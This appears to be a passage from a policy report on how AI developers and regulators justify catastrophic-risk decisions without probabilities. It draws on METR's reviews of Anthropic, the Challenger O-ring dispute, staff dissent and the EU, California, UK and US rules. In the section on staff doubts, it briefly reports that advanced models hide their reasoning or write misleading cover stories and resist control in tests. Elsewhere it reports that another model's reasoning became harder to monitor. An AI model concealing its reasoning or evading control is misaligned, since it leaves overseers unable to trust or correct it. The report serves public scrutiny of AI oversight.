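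METR also estimated for itself how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

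Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounted for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

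METR then had to judge how much of the increase was due to AI. Its subjective estimate was about 80% by October. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether the company had crossed a threshold of two therefore depends partly on whether one counts the whole increase or only AI's share, and partly on the baseline, since AI was already giving researchers some help in 2024 and 2025.

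In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight because someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and because faster experiments don't guarantee better ideas. The gap between 12 and 2 is another reason to be careful with staff surveys, though here the staff's answers would have made the danger look larger.

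On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the doubling.

Anthropic could expect a doubling soon and still believe that it hadn't happened by July, so this was not an admission that METR had been right about the July models. But it made the dispute over 1.97 much less important. If a rule requires proof of a doubling, a company could still be arguing about confidence intervals while its research speeds up. Including expectations in the rule lets the company act earlier, but it means relying on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check. That forecast should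 err toward expecting a doubling, because taking some precautions too soon is better than taking them too late.

### What METR could see and publish

The terms of METR's reviews changed considerably over the year. For the 2025 pilot, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. The terms for the later reviews were:

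| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The public report, a private supplement, answers to questions and material from an earlier review | It could veto the review or redact sensitive information, and did neither |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Only the internal version of the August report | It could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
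| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the accompanying assessment |

A veto can mislead the public even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic could secretly block a hostile review, readers would see only the reviews it had allowed and could infer very little from the absence of a hostile one. One of the terms in the spring reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

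Anthropic influenced the reviews in small ways. After it gave feedback on the October draft, METR made minor wording changes and clarifications but kept its conclusions. For the spring review, METR published one version about the report as it stood and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see that METR had dropped its complaint about the miscounted survey answer because it expected a correction rather than because it had changed its mind.

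The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR needs this access to do its work, so it has some reason not to antagonize the companies. Its reviews of Anthropic show little sign of such reluctance, since METR criticized the company's reasoning each time. METR's agreement with the final ratings is harder to assess, because it had far less evidence than Anthropic did, especially in October.

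In November the problem was instead that METR had seen a great deal but could publish only part of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and this is the kind of evidence other researchers would want to examine for themselves.

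Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. Publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but a company about to sell shares would have wanted to keep those methods secret anyway. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have been dangerous to publish.

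Cotra wrote that a careful reader could interpret METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to judge for themselves, and METR says they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

While that assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic will have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR had wanted to remove the general veto since the spring. METR will be able to check much more of the company's reasoning, but if Anthropic keeps the right to redact that it used in November, the public may not see much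 more of the evidence.

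## What happens when staff cannot quantify a concern?

The engineers who build a dangerous system usually see more of it than any outside reviewer, and one of them may notice a danger before anyone has the data to measure it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, believed it would be too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. They couldn't say how likely a disaster was, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

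### The night before the launch

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber-like O-rings, the second as a backup. After a flight in January 1985, its engineers found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. The launch had followed an unusually cold spell in Florida, and the engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F at launch, colder than on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, suspected that the cold had made the rings too stiff to seal the joints in time.

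Forecasters now expected about 26°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers raised the problem with NASA managers in two conference calls, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. After the first call, one NASA manager thought Thiokol had recommended a delay, while his boss thought it had only raised some questions.

On the second call, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings spring back. He could say only that conditions would be "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. Someone objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight in October, when the rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no further data. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, still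 recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. He later told the commission that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might have grounded the shuttle until April.

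Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the blackened grease, until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch and told NASA that the data were inconclusive.

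Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself looking for proof that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He realized only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

Not everyone on the call agreed that it had. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, quote another Thiokol employee who thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review. They also quote Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. But they find it hard to explain how NASA could have considered the shuttle ready unless it assumed the flight would succeed if nobody proved otherwise. Boisjoly had a personal stake in that conclusion, but Lund, who changed his mind and supported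 the launch, described the evening the same way.

There was a fixed temperature limit of 40°F, which could have made the argument about probability unnecessary. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, pointed it out. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. The fuel was the part of the rocket least affected by a cold night. McDonald called Mulloy's reply asinine, because such a huge mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero.

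### Could better data have settled it?

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

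The 24 earlier flights could not settle whether the engineers or the managers were right, because by the rule of three they only put an upper bound of about one in eight on the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. The Challenger disaster was much more informative, because a first loss on the 25th flight is almost 800 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about one in 68. The engineers' rough estimate was close, while the managers' was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

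An average for all flights doesn't show how much more dangerous a cold flight is. To see that, someone had to compare the temperature of each earlier flight with the damage to its O-rings. Records for 23 flights show a fairly clear pattern. The four coldest all had damage in the joints that worried the engineers, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%.

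The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used these flights to estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched. They fitted a logistic regression, a curve that converts a temperature into a probability. If *p* is the chance of damage at one of the shuttle's six joints of this kind and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

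| Temperature | Chance of damage at each joint | Expected number of damaged joints |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The last row is uncertain because it describes a temperature 22 degrees below any in the data. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of each degree runs from 0.023 to 0.208. At the low end, cooling from 53°F to 31°F would less than double the odds of damage, and at the high end it would multiply them by almost a hundred.

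A damaged ring can still hold back the gas, so the statisticians also did a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole joint. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. Their uncertainty distribution for the risk at 31°F had a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers for not showing this pattern. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that if they had drawn the right graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Their 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, and none related temperature to damage. According to *Case study*, a chapter of a statistics course, the engineers did show a plot but left out the undamaged flights. That is hard to reconcile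 with the charts Tufte describes.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's graph because they didn't have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them and much other data in September 1985 but received nothing. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with calculated O-ring temperatures, which can differ considerably. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at 53°F. If this second objection is right, it also weakens any regression that uses the same temperatures.

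The engineers had reasons to doubt that temperature was the whole explanation. The damage had appeared at different places on different joints, which suggested a problem with the putty that protected the rings. NASA had also raised the air pressure in its seal checks, and this could push the first ring out of position. Thompson had tested the rings between metal plates and found that they lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But when Thiokol fired boosters on the ground with the rings at 47°F to 50°F, the joints held.

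Tufte was right that the undamaged flights were essential evidence. But his criticism applies more to the two organizations than to the engineers on the call, because nobody had assembled the data in the four months after Boisjoly asked for them.

The engineers also weakened their case by asking for less than they wanted. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the problem, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying, so they objected only to launching in the cold. The leak at 75°F supported their larger worry that the joints were unsafe at any temperature, but on the call it counted against their objection to the cold.

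### What the engineers would have had to prove

Even the statisticians' estimate of a 13% chance of disaster would not have met the burden of proof Lund described. It left an 87% chance that the launch would go well, so nobody could have proved, even with perfect records, that the motor wouldn't work. Feynman made a similar point to Boisjoly during the hearings. Five of the six joints held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

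A burden of proof therefore works like a threshold for the probability of failure. If NASA would delay only for near-certain failure, the engineers had to show a probability close to 100%. If Thiokol had to show that the flight was safe, a failure probability of a few percent was far too high, and the company could not have shown that the risk was lower.

Better data are most useful when the threshold for acting is sensible, though a sensible threshold sometimes makes them unnecessary. Suppose losing a shuttle and its crew was 10,000 times as bad as waiting a few days. Waiting was then worthwhile if the cold raised the chance of a disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. NASA could have asked Boisjoly whether he thought it did, which would have been much easier to answer than what the probability was. The blackened grease was a good reason to say yes.

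Putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead will cause some needless delays, because somebody can object to every launch and most objections will be mistaken. Mulloy's complaint about April was reasonable in that respect. A company can reduce these delays by choosing precautions that do not stop the work.

### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined whether the model needed them, according to its report *Activating ASL3 protections*. Anthropic's rules required these protections for any model that reached a dangerous level of ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below that level. The company kept the option of removing the protections if further tests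 showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

This rule required the company to act unless someone could justify not acting, so an employee who suspected that Opus 4 was dangerous did not have to prove it. Thiokol's engineers would have won their argument under a similar rule.

Anthropic's decision was much easier than NASA's because Anthropic could take precautions and still release the model, while NASA's only precaution on the night was to wait. Anthropic's new filters blocked a narrow class of requests about weapons, though they required some extra computing and occasionally refused a harmless question. The company also added security measures, such as a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file like a model harder to steal. It had begun work on the protections in advance because it expected that upcoming models might need them, according to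 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, and said it had done so. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had not publicly defined that level, although it had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching this point. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic itself decided whether it had met the requirement, and outsiders can't easily check that decision without a description of the level.

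### Staff doubts in November 2026

By late 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

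Their main reason is that the evidence itself may be misleading. Researchers have monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide it or write a misleading "cover story". If so, better models could produce more reassuring records without being any safer. An employee who believes this can't prove it from the records, and may have no more success than Boisjoly did when asked for a number.

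The article is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weak evidence of how common they are. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a twentieth of the staff or half of it. Companies could find out by surveying their staff, but they would need better questions than Anthropic used in its survey of 16 employees. Some of the sources also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The commission similarly concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

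OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is correct, and it is an important difference from Challenger. Keeping the shuttle on the launch pad would have prevented its failure in flight, but unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Employees worried about such models therefore need a say in how the company trains and uses them, as well as in what it releases.

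### Who can object, and who hears about it?

Boisjoly told the commission that he had been free to make his case and that managers have the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Part of the failure came afterward, when the objection didn't reach the people in charge of the launch.

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy joined a call with Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings because he considered it settled at his own level. The director of Mulloy's NASA center heard about the argument at five in the morning, but understood that everyone had ended up agreeing. The launch director did not hear about it, and later testified that he would not have launched if he had known. That was easy to say after the disaster, but he should at least have had the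 choice. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of the O-ring problem, six times in a row, and Aldrich did not know the restriction existed.

AI companies have set up several ways for staff to object. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an alert system for urgent incidents, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy. In March 2026, Anthropic published changes that added more channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

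Protecting people who report violations is valuable, but it would not have helped Boisjoly much. Mulloy maintained that nobody had broken a launch rule, and he was right under his reading of the 40°F limit. The employees in Mills's article have a similar problem, since a company can follow its policy fully and still release a model its own researchers think is unsafe. They object to the judgment, so their objection has to reach whoever makes it.

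At Anthropic, the response to a concern that staff cannot quantify depends partly on the argument for going ahead. The company sometimes reasons that a model adds little to existing risk, for example because competitors have similar models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that decisions based partly on this reasoning need approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to choose some of the directors. This rule is sensible because the argument is tempting and could justify almost any release, and a similar rule would have been good for Mulloy's waivers.

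Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, models that reach a warning level go to internal review bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. Managers at all three companies can therefore overrule the people who raise an alarm, as they could at Thiokol. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its arrangements may be changing.

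The companies also differ in what they record. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it decided to continue developing or releasing its models. But a report can mention that staff disagreed, as the February 2026 report did, and still leave out who objected and why. The signed fax that Thiokol sent the night before the Challenger launch, recommending that it go ahead, also left this out, and the director of Mulloy's center found the fax reassuring. A better rule would require each risk report to include the strongest internal objection, in the objector's own words if possible, and require whoever approves the release to answer it in writing.

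Outside reviewers can also escalate an objection that a manager considers settled. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. An engineer in Boisjoly's position could tell such an assessor about a concern without having to quantify it. This will help most if the assessor can take the concern to the board before a release.

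Anthropic clarified its policy in 2026 to say that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require a pause. NASA was also free to delay the Challenger launch on January 28, 1986. Staff who want a pause still have to make the case for it to their managers, and their only evidence may be qualitative, like the Challenger engineers' photographs of blackened grease.

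## What do AI rules require as justification?

A company that releases a model despite its own employees' doubts may also have to justify the decision to a government. The EU and California both have laws on how developers of the most capable models must handle catastrophic risks, but neither requires developers to give a probability. The EU requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. California mainly requires disclosure, and bans companies from misleading people about catastrophic risk. Britain has no such law, and the US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments.

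### The EU lets companies choose their own criteria

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The code lets them estimate a risk in numbers, scores or words, but it requires them to set and justify criteria for how much risk they will accept.

Ziosi and colleagues write that in ordinary risk management, an organization sets such criteria first, then analyzes the risk and compares the result with the criteria. A company that sets the criteria after seeing the result can declare that result acceptable.

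Setting criteria first doesn't stop a company from choosing lenient ones. One developer might accept a 1% chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack, and another might accept any risk it rates "moderate". Both may satisfy the code if they give reasons, and an official would find it hard to tell which accepts more risk.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself and request corrective measures. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Commission has little power over the definitions it enforces, because the companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

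Martino Lena cites, among other examples, OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it scored GPT-6 Astra's tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 32 wrong and refuses eight. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 68% if they count as successes. If the danger threshold is 65%, the scoring rule determines whether the model crosses it. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same practice for an earlier model and gives a sensible reason for it, which is that refusals could otherwise hide what a model can do. But the rule is still a choice to risk overestimating a model's abilities rather than underestimating them, and a reader could easily take it for a technical detail.

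OpenAI's release of Astra is harder to defend as caution, because the company had found that the model's written reasoning had become more difficult to monitor. Better science could measure this loss of monitorability more precisely, but it couldn't establish how much loss is acceptable.

Martino Lena wants the Commission to keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make such choices, and to require each company to say what it chose and why. Officials could then notice if one company was consistently more lenient than the rest, but they would learn less if all were equally lenient. Martino Lena does not want the Commission to set fixed safety standards, because the technology is changing too fast.

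The criticism slightly understates the Commission's power, because the Commission can test a model itself instead of accepting a company's measurements. If its testers got a model to break into a network after the company had said the model couldn't, the company would have to respond to that result. But a test shows only what a model can do, and the Commission would still be comparing the result with a limit that the company had chosen.

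### What California makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but these summaries aren't public.

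A risk counts as catastrophic under the law if it is "foreseeable and material" and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so a company that puts the chance of such an incident at 0.1% has no official figure to compare it with.

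*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. That is a reasonable way to begin when so little is known, provided somebody checks the disclosures.

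Verification is the weak part of SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they treat the frameworks' level of detail as something the state still has to decide. Several people who worked on their report have since joined organizations with a stake in that decision, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' summaries.

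### When is a risk judgment a false statement?

SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators added this exception by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the law's main duties.

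The ban is easy to apply to statements of fact, such as a company's claim that it ran 10,000 tests when it ran 1,000. It is much harder to apply to a claim like "the risk is very low", which expresses a degree of belief that no single outcome can prove true or false.

The exception gives investigators something more definite to examine, because a company must meet two conditions, good faith and reasonableness. Good faith depends on what the company believed. If its risk team had privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a public rating of "very low" would be hard to call honest. Reasonableness depends on the grounds for the belief. Executives may sincerely think a model is harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet, but sincerity alone would not protect them if nobody had looked for problems.

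A lack of data is presumably one of the circumstances that determine what is reasonable. If so, a company can lawfully make a claim about risk without a failure record or a calculated probability, but it needs to show what it knew at the time and how that led to its conclusion. A safety case or a documented expert elicitation would help show this, especially if it recorded the objections, while an undocumented meeting would not help much, even if everyone present had reasoned well.

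The law lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could then compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. METR found that the private version was less definite about the pace of research than the public one.

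The ban may make companies vaguer, because a published range of 0.1% to 1% is easier to compare with a company's internal estimates than the word "low". Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated a similar worry, that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. One replied that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to give enough detail. This seems right, so the ban's value depends on how much detail California requires in the summaries.

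### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute about SB 53 concerned a threshold that OpenAI had worded loosely. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the "Critical" that Astra later reached. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment at the High level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

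OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It had said so in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

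If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI's position is weak. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in its system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm as adequate safeguards for internal use would have to.

If OpenAI is right about the wording, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests, such as the benchmark TerminalBench, and on the judgment of its own experts. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw the model continue to make progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's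 test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI handled this uncertainty in opposite ways within the same document. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking abilities were High, but treated them as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. Under the rule it used for hacking, it would probably have had to add them.

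OpenAI's intended rule may still be sensible. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of long tasks is less likely to escape or sabotage research successfully. But a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure well will apply only when the company decides it should.

Good faith would give OpenAI only a partial defense under SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. The duty to follow the framework is in a separate part of the law and has no such exception, so an honest misreading of the framework could still be a violation.

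OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the sentence before the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can also meet its commitments by weakening them first, though it has to disclose the change.

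Companies will have a reason to write vague safety frameworks if they can later interpret each ambiguity in their own favor. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and California could treat these frameworks similarly. When Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about the case, it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Britain considers who should set the limit

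The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks companies should not be setting these limits. It says the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that the country has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

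The committee has a good argument. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but whether the public should bear that risk is a question of values, and the company gains from answering yes. However, if the government set a numerical limit, neither developers nor officials would have the data to show whether a model met it. The government would do better to specify which abilities trigger which safeguards, and what evidence a developer needs to show that a model lacks those abilities.

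Another of the ten gaps is that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that nothing guarantees action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. Even with full access, the institute couldn't verify a probability of catastrophe, but it could repeat tests, examine how thoroughly the company had searched for problems, and look for dangers missing from the company's list.

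The government has not promised a law. In September, before the report came out, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went somewhat further in evidence to Parliament, announcing four non-binding principles, including independent verification by experts who might work inside the companies (Byrne, 2026). He presented them as the start of an international discussion before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

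Burnham based this partly on a risk judgment without a number. The AI Security Institute had written to him that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Like METR's "plausibly", "could" doesn't specify a probability. This hardly mattered for Burnham's purpose, because starting a discussion is worthwhile even if the danger is fairly unlikely. A minister who wanted to block the release of a particular model would need a more definite judgment about it.

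### Voluntary audits and bills in Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but has no common standard for judging whether the procedures are good enough.

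*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from 2026, would fill this gap with government-set hazard levels, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would define the levels, attach safeguards to each, and publish them within six months, and independent examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies. Like the fixed requirements for nuclear plants, these safeguards would not depend on a calculated probability. But while biologists know a good deal about the viruses they classify, an examiner would have had to place GPT-5.3-Codex on the scale without a reliable test of its autonomy.

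Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, and none had become law by December 4, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much a developer would have to justify, and to whom:

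| Proposal | Main difference | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

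The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

The MONITOR Act would change the burden of proof the most. Under SB 53, a company can release a model once it has published its summaries, and the state has to find a violation afterward. If a company needed approval first, uncertainty would count against the release, and officials would have to decide how much evidence is enough for a harm that has never happened. A developer that disagreed would probably challenge the decision in court.

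## Do courts accept risk judgments without numbers?

Courts in the United States and the EU have often accepted risk judgments without numbers, and have overturned some despite their numbers. Judges usually ask whether the law gave the regulator the power to act, whether the regulator considered the evidence, and whether its reasons make sense. If a regulator blocked an AI model and the developer sued, the judge would not try to work out how dangerous the model was.

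The main American test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A court can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, applies this test and notes that the challenger has the burden of persuasion.

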